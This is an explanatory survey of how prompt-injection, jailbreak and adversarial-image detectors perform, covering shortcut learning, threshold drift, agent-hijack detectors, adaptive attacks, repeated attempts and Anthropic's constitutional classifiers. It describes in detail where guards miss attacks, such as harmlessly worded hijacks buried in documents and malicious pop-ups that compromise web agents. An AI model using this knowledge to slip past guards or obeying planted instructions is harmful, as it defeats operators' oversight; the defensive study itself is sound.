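The type of attack is a poor guide to how well a detector will do. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain plainly harmful requests, but the detector caught 90.8% of those in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench when it had not trained on them. Results also depend on the language model. On InjecAgent, a set of injections planted in the output of software tools, the Llama detector caught 98.9% of attacks and the smallest Qwen detector caught none.

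Part of the drop in AUROC may come from pooling the scores of many detectors, each trained with a different dataset left out, because their scales may not match. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some held-out datasets to 0.73 on another. Calculating AUROC within a single dataset avoids this problem. For Llama, it ranged from 0.994 on Safeguard to 0.655 on BIPIA, where the detector had lost most of its ability to separate attacks from clean inputs.

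Leave-one-dataset-out testing can also be too harsh or too lenient a test for shortcuts. Removing Mosscap takes away nearly every example of password extraction, so the detector can no longer learn real features of those attacks, as well as features peculiar to the dataset. When a similar dataset remains in training, the test is easier than detecting a new kind of attack. Fomin found that accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench averaged 71.1% when the detector had trained on one of them, and 44.6% when it had trained on neither.

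### Attempts to remove the shortcuts

A simple classifier using features from a sparse autoencoder could identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

To find out which features act as shortcuts, Fomin measured how much each one depends on a single dataset. Let w_j be the weight of feature j in a detector trained on all datasets, and w_j(−i) its weight when dataset i is missing. The feature's retention is

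r_j = the smallest value of w_j(−i) / w_j over all datasets i.

A retention near 1 means no single dataset matters much to the feature's weight. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this rule, shortcuts made up 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features in Llama and 44% in Gemma. The Llama figure rises from 14% to 56% as the cut-off rises from 0.3 to 0.7.

The rule may count some useful features as shortcuts. A feature that responds to password extraction would lose its weight without Mosscap, even if it detected such attacks perfectly. Mosscap accounts for 6 of the 14 shortcuts in Llama, more than any other dataset.

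Fomin then tried seven remedies, the first six on Llama and the last on Gemma.

| Remedy | Change in average result on held-out datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Training the detector to hide which dataset a prompt came from | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the model's activity that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving more weight to small datasets | −1.0 |
| The same, with a milder weighting | −0.5 |
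| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing attacks and harmless prompts within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Deleting the 22 shortcut features | +0.7 |

None of the seven remedies came close to closing the gap. Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy on one set of email injections by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4, whereas removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. The information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack. Deleting the 14 shortcuts in Llama lowered the average AUROC only from 0.867 to 0.866, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. All seven remedies used the same datasets, so the results don't show whether more varied training data would help.

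### Near-perfect on one benchmark, no better than chance on another

In a starker example from *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, researchers trained five detectors on AgentDrift, a synthetic collection of records of agents' actions, and tested them on records from AgentDojo. The AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. When they trained the same designs on AgentDojo and tested them on other AgentDojo tasks, the AUROCs were between 0.74 and 0.996, so AgentDojo's records contain enough information to detect hijacked agents.

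One detector that weighs the words in a record had an AUROC of 0.999 within AgentDrift and 0.996 within AgentDojo, but only 0.520 when trained on AgentDrift and tested on AgentDojo. In AgentDrift, the text "2026" occurs in 74% of the harmless training records and in fewer than 5% of those with an attack. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases occur in 99.6% of the records of hijacked agents and in no harmless record. A rule that checks only for these phrases has an AUROC of 0.998. They also occur in 94.7% of the records where the attack failed, so they are signs of an attempted attack, not of whether the agent obeyed.

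AlignmentCheck, a detector trained on neither benchmark, did much better. It uses a general language model to judge whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930, though its developers had already evaluated its instructions on AgentDojo, which may have helped. Its built-in decision rule flagged 90.0% of hijacked agents, but also 17.3% of harmless records.

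One failure had a more specific cause, which retraining partly fixed. The detector read the sequence of tools an agent used and represented every unknown tool with a single code that never occurred in training. When the researchers hid all tool names in the test, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674, and its FRR at an unchanged threshold rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. They then trained a version with a random 20% of tool names hidden. Its FRR stayed between 5% and 7% however many names they hid in the test, and its AUROC fell only to 0.794.

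### One threshold carried to new attacks

Biswas found that fixed thresholds caused many false rejections on new kinds of harmless text, and also measured how many attacks the same four detectors missed. Three are released detectors that Biswas did not retrain, and the fourth is Qwen2.5-7B. Biswas set the thresholds to give an FRR of 1% on 399 harmless prompts from deepset, a public set of direct prompt injections and harmless questions.

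Two of the new attack sets consist of emails and tables with an instruction added at the end. In one set, the instruction inserts a scam or misinformation. In the other, it hijacks the answer in a way that sounds harmless, such as by asking for a reply in emoji or in code. The table shows miss rates.

| Detector | Direct injections | Scams and misinformation in documents | Hijacks in documents | Jailbreaks |
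|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 54.8% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 13.6% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger version | 53.2% | 21.7% | 69.3% | 1.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller version | 83.7% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2% | 46.7% | 80.5% | 8.1% |

The detectors already missed many direct injections, so the move to new data does not explain all the misses. All four did worst on the hijacks.

Many of the missed attacks worked. Biswas gave the document injections to two small open language models with no other protection, and 41% succeeded on the first and 43% on the second. Of the attacks that worked on the first model, ProtectAI-v2 had missed 64%, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 60% and the smaller Prompt-Guard-2 97%. Missed attacks succeeded about as often as detected ones, so there was no sign that the detectors missed mainly weak attacks.

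A further experiment suggests why the detectors missed them. ProtectAI-v2 gave harmlessly worded hijack instructions an average score of 0.523 on their own, but only 0.070 inside a document. The added length did not cause the drop, because the instructions scored 0.600 with 600 characters of meaningless padding around them and 0.007 with 600 characters of ordinary document text. Both versions of Prompt-Guard-2 scored the instructions close to zero with or without a document. These two detectors seem to react to harmful wording, which the instructions do not contain.

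### Misses that look safe

The missed attacks scored close to zero on average, not just below the threshold. Biswas treated each score as the probability of an attack and averaged one minus the score over the misses. The result was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every combination of detector and attack set with enough misses to measure. An operator who sends only uncertain cases to a human reviewer would not catch these attacks, because they score like ordinary clean inputs.

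This measure is high partly because the thresholds are low. With a threshold of 0.004, as for the larger Prompt-Guard-2, any missed attack scores below 0.004, so the average is at least 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and reports that the misses had average scores of about 0.001 to 0.007, between a thirtieth and a half of the detector's threshold. The measure was as high for direct injections, so the new attacks did not cause the high values.

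A standard check of the scores can fail to reveal the problem. If scores are well calibrated, about 20% of the inputs that score 0.2 are attacks. The pooled calibration error groups inputs by score and calculates

Σ (n_b / N) |c_b − a_b|, summed over all groups b,

where n_b is the number of inputs in group b, N is the total number of inputs, c_b is the group's average score and a_b is the share of attacks in it. If m attacks score close to zero, they add at most m/N to the error. When attacks are rare, even missing all of them barely changes the result.

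On documents with scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had a pooled error of 0.062. A detector that scored every document zero would have had a pooled error of 0.072, because only 60 of the 838 documents contained attacks. Over the attacks alone, the average gap between the score and 1 was 0.907, which shows how low the attacks scored in a way the pooled error does not. This gap is not strictly a calibration error, since even a well-calibrated detector gives low scores to attacks that it cannot tell from clean inputs.

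### Misplaced threshold or lost separation?

When detection falls on new data, the operator needs to know whether moving the threshold would help. A simple test can tell:

1. Collect clean inputs of the new kind and set the threshold on them to give the original FRR.
2. Measure the detection rate for the new attacks at this threshold.
3. Compare it with the detection rate for the old attacks at the same FRR.

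If detection recovers, the threshold was set incorrectly. If it stays low, the detector no longer separates attacks from legitimate inputs well at that FRR and needs different training or features. Biswas ran this test on the three released detectors.

| Detector | New attacks | FRR, original threshold | Miss rate, original threshold | Miss rate, threshold reset to an FRR of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
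| ProtectAI-v2 | Scams and misinformation | 39.7% | 65.0% | 98.3% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | Hijacks | 39.7% | 69.3% | 99.3% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | Jailbreaks | 1.3% | 13.6% | 14.1% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger version | Scams and misinformation | 14.5% | 21.7% | 68.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger version | Hijacks | 14.5% | 69.3% | 96.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller version | Hijacks | 2.7% | 96.7% | 100.0% |

Resetting the threshold made detection worse because the original threshold rejected far too many clean documents. At the original threshold, ProtectAI-v2 caught 35% of the scams and misinformation but rejected 40% of clean documents, which is worse than rejecting documents at random. Its scores no longer separated attacks from clean documents, and so many clean documents scored close to 1 that the new threshold had to be at the very top of the scale.

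Biswas presents Qwen2.5-7B as the opposite case. On hijacks it missed 80.5% of attacks, but its AUROC was 0.909 and it rejected only 0.1% of clean documents, so the threshold was too high for this data. Biswas did not report the miss rate at a reset threshold, and a high AUROC does not guarantee that resetting it would fully restore detection. If the model's scores were bell-shaped, then with this AUROC it would catch about 33% of hijacks at an FRR of 1%, compared with 19.5% at the original threshold. SpecGuard, whose scores shift when users bring a new task, is a clearer case of a misplaced threshold, at least for chat, mathematics and programming.

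The test is worth repeating at several FRRs, because a slightly higher one may restore detection, as it did for MTK with one family of attacks in the study by Tehabsim and colleagues. Raising the FRR does not restore ProtectAI-v2's detection of document injections, because its AUROC on them is below 0.5.

### Detectors for agents

Liu set new thresholds for each test set, so the low detection rates in that study reflect detector scores that no longer separated injections from clean outputs well. At these thresholds, PIGuard caught nearly all injections on BIPIA but almost none on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it caught almost three-quarters of the AgentDojo injections but also rejected 20% of clean outputs from the same test.

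Liu obtained realistic inputs by replaying the correct sequence of tool calls for each AgentDojo and τ-bench task without a language model. One replay produced clean outputs, and another ran with attacks planted in the data. Liu labelled an output as attacked if it differed from its clean version. Searching for the attack text instead can miss attacks because AgentDojo sometimes reformats that text.

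Liu ranked fifteen detectors on each test set and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the detection rankings, τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, the two agent benchmarks. With only fifteen detectors, none of these values is distinguishable from chance. The rankings by false rejection rate at the default threshold were more stable, with a τ of 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks. For an operator, a detector's results on another agent benchmark are therefore a better guide to its false rejections than to its detection.

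Liu also examined the training data of the two detectors whose developers had published enough of it. PIGuard had trained on 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, which explains its high score there. Detection fell only from 97.9% to 95.1% when Liu removed the attacks that were in BIPIA's training half, so remembering particular attacks was not the main reason for the score. The remaining attacks were new to PIGuard but came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of text.

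PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks in InjecAgent, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. When Liu planted InjecAgent's attacks in τ-bench outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks from its training data and 55.8% of the outputs containing other attacks. Training on an attack's wording did not improve detection when the surrounding text was new, although this comparison includes only nine attacks absent from the training data.

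Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, was trained on other collections of documents and tool outputs with planted instructions. Liu searched this training data for exact copies of the benchmarks' attacks and found none, but it could still contain paraphrases. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training inputs. The evidence supports this for PIGuard and Horizon-Labs, but training on agent data is not always enough. Sheltron, another detector trained for agents, caught 95.2% of injections on τ-bench but only 20.1% on AgentDojo.

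Detection also depends on the attacker's goal. In some BIPIA injections, the attacker asks the model to do an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the next best detector 39%, and every other approach at most 20%.

### The best detector depends on the test

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* reports the same instability for detectors trained on the same data. The researchers trained each detector on 694 prompts from three public datasets and repeated this with three random splits. They then tested the detectors on prompts from those datasets and from three new combinations of datasets. The table gives average detection at an FRR of 1%, with the threshold set on each test.

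| Detector | Familiar datasets | Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | Injections and harmless prompts with trigger words | Injections and ordinary harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 27.6% | 11.1% | 23.2% | 3.8% |
| RoBERTa | 55.1% | 43.6% | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| DeBERTa | 74.4% | 33.7% | 35.2% | 9.8% |

The researchers adapted two small language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, for detection. DeBERTa's detection rate fell by more than half on every new test, even though the researchers reset the threshold each time. The figures for familiar datasets are imprecise because that test had only 40 harmless prompts, so a single false rejection means an FRR of 2.5%. DeBERTa's result on the test with trigger words also varied greatly between splits. Both the attacks and the clean inputs changed in these tests, so the results do not show how much each change affected detection.

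The researchers also compared the detectors at a single threshold, which they chose to maximize the average F1 of the two classes on familiar validation data. RoBERTa scored highest on the familiar datasets (0.95), DeBERTa on harmful requests (0.75), and plain word counts on the test with trigger words (0.81). On the last test, a combination of text meaning and hand-written rules scored highest (0.73).

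A change that improves a detector on familiar data can make it worse on other data. The researchers added flags to the word-count detector for phrases typical of attacks, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. The flags raised the AUROC from 0.896 to 0.920 on familiar datasets but lowered it from 0.923 to 0.778 on the test with trigger words, where harmless prompts contain similar phrases.

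The researchers also tested LLM Guard, a released tool that uses ProtectAI-v2. At an FRR of 5%, it caught 33.3% of injections in the last test, more than any detector they had trained. It caught 0.3% when the harmless prompts contained trigger words.

### Where detection carried over

Some detectors keep working on new attacks. In Biswas's study, all four detectors caught at least 86% of jailbreaks with thresholds set on other data. ProtectAI-v2 did so with few false rejections, unlike the two versions of Prompt-Guard-2. Biswas attributes the good detection to the detectors' training, which probably included similar jailbreaks.

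How different the new attacks looked did not predict which ones the detectors would miss. Biswas trained a classifier to distinguish the direct injections from each new set of attacks, and its AUROC was at least 0.99 for every set, including both the jailbreaks and the hijacks.

Four of the detectors tested by Liu caught more than half of the injections on both agent benchmarks at an FRR of 1%.

| Detector | AgentDojo, three attack templates | AgentDojo, five other templates | τ-bench | BIPIA |
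|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 87.9% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 83.9% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger version | 69.4% | 78.8% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller version | 60.9% | 63.6% | 60.8% | 31.7% |

At their default thresholds, all four detectors rejected less than 1% of clean tool outputs on both agent benchmarks. The two benchmarks have different developers, tasks and data formats, so this is good evidence that detection can carry over between agent systems. The evidence is weaker for Wolf Defender, because its developers evaluated it on attacks from AgentDojo and have not published its training data. All four detectors did much worse on BIPIA.

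The best figures come from *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), which presents AdvGuard, a detector of attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions. The researchers held out each of four attack families in turn and trained AdvGuard on the other three. It caught an average of 99.98% of the unfamiliar attacks and rejected none of the roughly 1,000 harmless prompts in each test. But the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same pool, so a detector that had learned to recognize prompts from that pool and treated everything else as an attack could have achieved the same result.

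## What happens when the attacker aims at the gate?

An attacker who knows about a gate can keep changing an input until the gate accepts it. The detection rate on a fixed set of attacks is a poor measure of this risk, because it is an average over attacks and the attacker needs only one that works. Suppose a gate catches 99 of 100 known ways of altering an image. Its detection rate is 99%, but an attacker who tries all 100 always gets through.

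*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works. The attacker has to follow only the rules of the test, such as the largest allowed change to an image. The paper suggests running many attacks and counting only the best one for each image, as Stutz and colleagues did with their seven methods.

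For an image x with correct class y, the attacker needs an altered image x′ such that

- x′ is within distance ε of x,
- h(x′) is not y, so the classifier gets it wrong, and
- s(x′) ≤ t, so the gate accepts it.

Some tests make the attacker's task harder by requiring a specific wrong class. Robust error with detection counts the images for which a successful adversarial input x′ exists, together with the errors on clean images.

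If the operator lowers the threshold, an adaptive attacker can look for inputs with even lower scores. The lower threshold may then cause more false rejections without detecting more attacks.

### Ten detectors tested again

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers against three attackers who differ in how much they know about the detector. The first does not know that there is a detector and only tries to fool the classifier. The second knows how the operator built and trained the detector but has no access to it. The third knows everything about the detector.

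Even against the first attacker, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had reported. Against the third, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could get past every detector with changes too small to see.

The table shows three of the detectors on MNIST. Without a detector, the alteration needed to fool the classifier had an average size of 2.05.

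| Detector | Attacks detected, attacker unaware | Attack success, attacker fully informed | Average size of alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra "attack" class | 98.5% | 100% | 2.26 |
| Separate network trained on attacks | 98% | 100% | 2.31 |
| Disagreement between randomised copies of the classifier | 75% | 98% | 3.68 |

The first two detectors did best in the easier test, but an informed attacker could defeat them by altering the image only about 10% more. The third forced the attacker to make changes that people might begin to notice. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten they had not completely broken, although on CIFAR-10 the changes needed were still invisible.

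The first informed attack on the third detector failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. A different attack then succeeded 98% of the time. An evaluation that stopped after the first attack would have overstated the detector's protection. A failed attack alone doesn't show whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak.

### Later tests had similar results

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises how researchers kept proposing defences and others kept breaking them. In 2018, seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference were found to rely on obfuscated gradients, and adaptive attacks got past all seven. Gradients show how small changes to the input affect the output. These defences made that information hard for an attacker to use, but did not make the classifier itself more robust.

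By 2020, developers usually tested their defences against adaptive attacks before publishing. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke thirteen published defences that had been tested this way. They found no single strategy that worked against all thirteen, and concluded that such evaluations cannot be automated because the attack has to fit the defence.

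In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021), Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues tested four detectors of adversarial images that nobody had yet broken. An attack succeeded only if the classifier assigned the image to a wrong class picked at random beforehand and the detector accepted the image. The table shows results for attacks that changed each pixel by at most 1% of the brightness range.

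| Detector | Attack success in the original evaluation | New test, FRR of 5% | New test, FRR of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 93% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 44% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | at most 9% | 93% | 77% |
| SPAM | 3% | 99% | 54% |

With changes limited to about 3% of the brightness range, attacks succeeded every time against all four detectors at an FRR of 5%. A stricter threshold helped little, since even a gate that rejected half of all clean images would have let through between 44% and 93% of attacks (last column). The result for SPAM is slightly less direct, because Bryniarski and colleagues kept the original detector's image features but replaced its final decision stage with a small neural network.

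### Accuracy under attack at each false rejection rate

A few developers tested their gates against adaptive attacks from the start. *Deep neural rejection against adversarial examples* (Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues, 2020) presents a gate that reads three layers of an image classifier. At each layer, a small additional classifier gives every class a score, which falls as the image becomes less like the training images of that class. Another classifier combines these scores, and the gate rejects the image if no combined score is high enough. Training the gate requires no attack images.

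Sotgiu and colleagues attacked the gate with full knowledge of it and plotted how accuracy falls as the allowed alteration grows. Rejecting an altered image counts as a success and rejecting a clean one as an error, as in robust error with detection.

The first plot helps check the attack. An attacker allowed to make large enough changes could replace the whole image with a picture of something else, so accuracy should fall to zero. If it doesn't, the attack is probably too weak and the reported accuracy too high.

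The other plot shows accuracy under attack against the false rejection rate. It lets an operator see how much protection the gate adds as false rejections increase, which a single accuracy figure would not show. Sotgiu and colleagues chose a false rejection rate of 10% for their main results. At that rate, Deep Neural Rejection did better under attack than the unprotected classifier and slightly better than an earlier gate that uses only the last layer. As the alterations grew larger, attacked images became indistinguishable from ordinary images of the wrong class, and both gates stopped detecting them.

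An FRR of 10% would be far too high for a chatbot, but it might suit a system that can simply take another photograph.

### Testing the attack before trusting the defence

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues proposed a way to tell whether an attack fails because the defence is strong or because the attack is weak. For each clean image, their binarization test gives the attack a problem that is known to have a solution.

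1. Make many slightly altered copies of the image, and at least one copy with the largest alteration allowed.
2. Keep the classifier under test but replace its last layer with one that has only two answers. Train this layer to give one answer for the clean image and the slightly altered copies, and the other answer for the strongly altered copy.
3. Run the original attack on this modified classifier. The strongly altered copy is a successful attack by construction, so an adequate attack should find it or something similar.
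4. Try the same number of random alterations. If these also succeed most of the time, the test is too easy to reveal anything.

An attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of images. If it fails, its results on the original defence mean little, because it has missed adversarial inputs that certainly exist.

Gates need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the detector must accept the planted image. But an attack that ignores the detector could pass this version if the detector rarely rejects anything. The inverted version therefore requires the attack to find an image that the detector rejects. An attack has to pass both versions to show that it takes the detector into account.

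Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, all of which turned out to be breakable. Eleven evaluations failed, including all three that involved detectors. One developer team had attacked only the classifier, not its detector. That attack scored 26% on the regular version and 63% on the inverted one. An attack that scored 99% cut the system's accuracy under attack from the reported 99% to below 12%. In another case, a programming error had weakened the attack, which found only 4% of the planted images. Fixing the error and searching for longer reduced accuracy under attack from about 60% to at most 1%.

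A flawed evaluation can still pass the test, and two did. In one, the attack worked, but the researchers had aimed it away from the classifier's own answer instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. In the other, the test was so easy that random alterations succeeded more than 75% of the time.

Conversely, four of the improved attacks broke their target defences but failed the test. One was Bryniarski and colleagues' attack on Honeypot, so a stronger attack on that detector may exist.

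### A detector from 2026

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a detector on attacks aimed at the detector itself. The detector, called a verifier, is a second network that starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to recognise the original class of attacked images. The gate's score is one minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's chosen class. They set a separate threshold for each predicted class, using the quantile rule with a target FRR of 5%, and measured an FRR between 5.1% and 5.6%.

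The researchers attacked the detector with full knowledge of it. The table shows the share of attacks the detector accepted, among images the classifier assigned to the attacker's chosen class. Attacks in the second column had a limit on the change to each pixel, as in training, and those in the third had a limit on the total change across the image. The last column shows the best of four simpler detectors, each under a per-pixel attack aimed at its own score.

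| Images | Accepted, per-pixel limit | Accepted, total limit | Accepted by the best simpler detector, per-pixel limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 95.6% | 98.0% |
| SVHN | 56.9% | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| STL-10 (photographs) | 51.3% | 37.6% | 99.7% |

Training on adaptive attacks helped. In a test on CIFAR-10, the verifier accepted 53.8% of attacks with this training and 99.8% without it. But even the trained verifier missed more than half of the attacks it was trained to detect, while rejecting 5% of clean images. At an FRR of 1%, it caught only 21.5% to 29.0% of those attacks. On two of the three image datasets, the protection almost disappeared when the attacker was under a different kind of limit.

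Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not run the binarization test. They report that their attacks produced the chosen wrong class at least 96.4% of the time. This shows that the attacks could fool the classifier, but stronger attacks against the verifier may exist, so the figures in the table are lower bounds.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no current defence is at once efficient enough for large models, backed by a guarantee and robust in practice against the range of attacks deployed systems face. Tramèr's proof that detection is nearly as hard as correct classification helps explain why detectors have not provided an easy solution.

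### Repeated attempts

Even a gate that an attacker rarely gets past can fail against persistence. If each attempt has an independent chance q of passing, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | more than 99.9% |

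A gate that detects 99% of attacks has a 63% chance of letting at least one through in 100 attempts. Cutting the miss rate from 1% to 0.1% only increases the number of attempts the attacker needs for the same chance of success by a factor of about ten.

Real attempts are not independent. If a gate with a fixed rule rejects an attack once, it will reject the same attack every time, and small variations may fail for the same reason. But an attacker who learns from each rejection can improve the next attempt. The true chance of success may therefore be lower or higher than in the table. Once an attack gets through, the attacker can reuse or share it.

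An operator can respond by limiting how many requests an account may send, or by banning accounts after several rejections. Suppose the operator bans an account at its third rejection and each attack has a 1% chance of passing. The attacker then has about a 3% chance of success per account and needs about 34 accounts on average. A ban is therefore a good defence if a new account requires an identity check or a costly subscription, but not if accounts are free.

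Banning users also requires a very low FRR. An honest user who sends 1,000 messages a month to a gate with an FRR of 1% can expect ten false rejections. A rule that bans users at their third rejection in a month would ban more than 99% of such users. With an FRR of 0.05%, it would ban about 1.4% of them, assuming that false rejections occur independently. In practice, false rejections are concentrated among certain users, such as people who work in security or write in an unfamiliar dialect, and these users would be banned much more often. A human review before each ban would protect them but would take staff time.

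None of this limits an attacker who has a copy of the gate. Anyone can download an open guard model and test attacks against it privately, and the operator sees only the finished attack.

### The price of retraining on known attacks

After discovering a new attack, an operator can add examples of it to the training data. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured how this can affect false rejections. The researchers studied AI agents that carry out tasks on websites and may encounter a malicious pop-up. Some agents see only a screenshot, while others also receive a list of the buttons and links on the page. The researchers counted an agent as compromised if it completed the attacker's goal, such as entering login details on a fake page or downloading a file.

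Zhang and colleagues note that adaptive attackers had already bypassed twelve defences for language models that appeared robust against fixed attacks, and their own results follow the same pattern. SnapGuard, the best defence against fixed pop-ups, limited the compromise rate to 24.3% for screenshot agents and 15.9% for the other type. When attackers could adapt their pop-ups to SnapGuard, the rates rose to 78.3% and 80.6%. Most other defences had little effect even on the fixed pop-ups, which compromised about 90% of unprotected agents. The average compromise rate of about 92% under adaptive attack therefore includes many defences that were already ineffective against fixed pop-ups, as well as a few that failed only when attackers adapted.

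The attackers had at most ten attempts per page. Pages that succeeded against one agent also compromised two other agents with the same defences in 84% to 95% of cases on average. The attackers had made no earlier attempts on those two agents, so limiting requests to them would not have helped.

The researchers then retrained a detector called WARD-2B on their attack pages. They measured false alarms on pages where a legitimate notice replaced the malicious pop-up, and on harmless pop-ups from another benchmark.

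| Measure | Original detector | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise, screenshot agents | 91.5% | 0% |
| Compromise, other agents | 87.0% | 0% |
| False alarms on legitimate notices, screenshot agents | 1.1% | 38.9% |
| False alarms on legitimate notices, other agents | 1.1% | 76.7% |
| False alarms on the other benchmark, screenshot agents | 0% | 45.6% |
| False alarms on the other benchmark, other agents | 0% | 42.1% |

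The malicious pop-ups imitate ordinary notices, such as a request to sign in again, so the detector may have learned to flag pop-ups in general. The FRRs apply only to pages with pop-ups. If one page in twenty has a harmless pop-up and the detector rejects none of the others, its overall FRR for screenshot agents would be about 1.9%. That is still high for an agent that visits many pages in one task.

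The drop to 0% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it was measured on fixed attack pages of the kind the detector had just trained on. Zhang and colleagues did not let attackers adapt to the retrained version. Retraining therefore certainly adds false alarms, but whether it protects against the next attack is unknown. Anthropic accepted a similar trade-off with its cybersecurity classifier for Fable 5.

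### Attacks that cause false rejections

An attacker may want the gate to reject legitimate requests. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, consider an attacker who slightly alters harmless pictures and posts them online. When people download the pictures and use them in requests to an AI service, its guard model blocks the requests. The attacker might be a competitor who wants the service to seem unreliable.

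Four guard models that check images and text together blocked at most 0.4% of realistic requests, such as asking for help with editing a photograph, when the pictures were unaltered. With altered pictures, they blocked between 70% and 86%, depending on the model, the collection of pictures and the size of the alteration. The attacker did not know what the users would write. The attacker could also choose which violation a model would falsely report. When the aim was violent crime, one model gave that label to about 80% of the altered pictures.

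An ordinary FRR test would not reveal this problem because it uses clean inputs, and these pictures are no longer clean, even though honest people submit them. If the service bans accounts after repeated rejections, the attacker could also get innocent users banned. An operator who responds to complaints by raising the threshold would let more real attacks through.

The attack needs a copy of the guard model. Images altered for one model caused the other three to block at most 3.7% of requests, so keeping the guard model private gives an operator considerable protection against this version of the attack. Simple image processing helped less. Compressing the images reduced the share of requests one model blocked from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing them reduced it to 61.4%.

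### Published figures for gates in live use

Anthropic has published the most detailed results for gates on a widely used chatbot. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers, one that checks requests to Claude and one that checks its responses. A language model writes their training examples, guided by a list of permitted and forbidden subjects called a constitution. The classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous field such as chemical or biological weapons. These matter because an attacker without expert knowledge would need answers to many such questions.

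Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). They knew the general design of the system, and after a first submission they learned which of their answers had counted as successful. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. One report seemed to, but only because an error in the surrounding software kept sending text briefly after the classifier had flagged it.

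The prototype also refused about 44% of real traffic, too much for a product. A later version, limited to chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. It blocked more than 95% of automatically generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the human attackers spent their thousands of hours on the prototype and never tested this version. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of subjects, the system refused about 1.74% of real traffic.

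Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested both properties on one system, the two-stage gate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the 0.05% refusal rate mentioned earlier. The first stage is a linear probe on the model's internal activity, which takes almost no compute to run. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, which judges the response together with the request. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the second classifier at 0.45.

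Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three earlier ones. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts by human attackers | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
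| Separate checks of requests and responses | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

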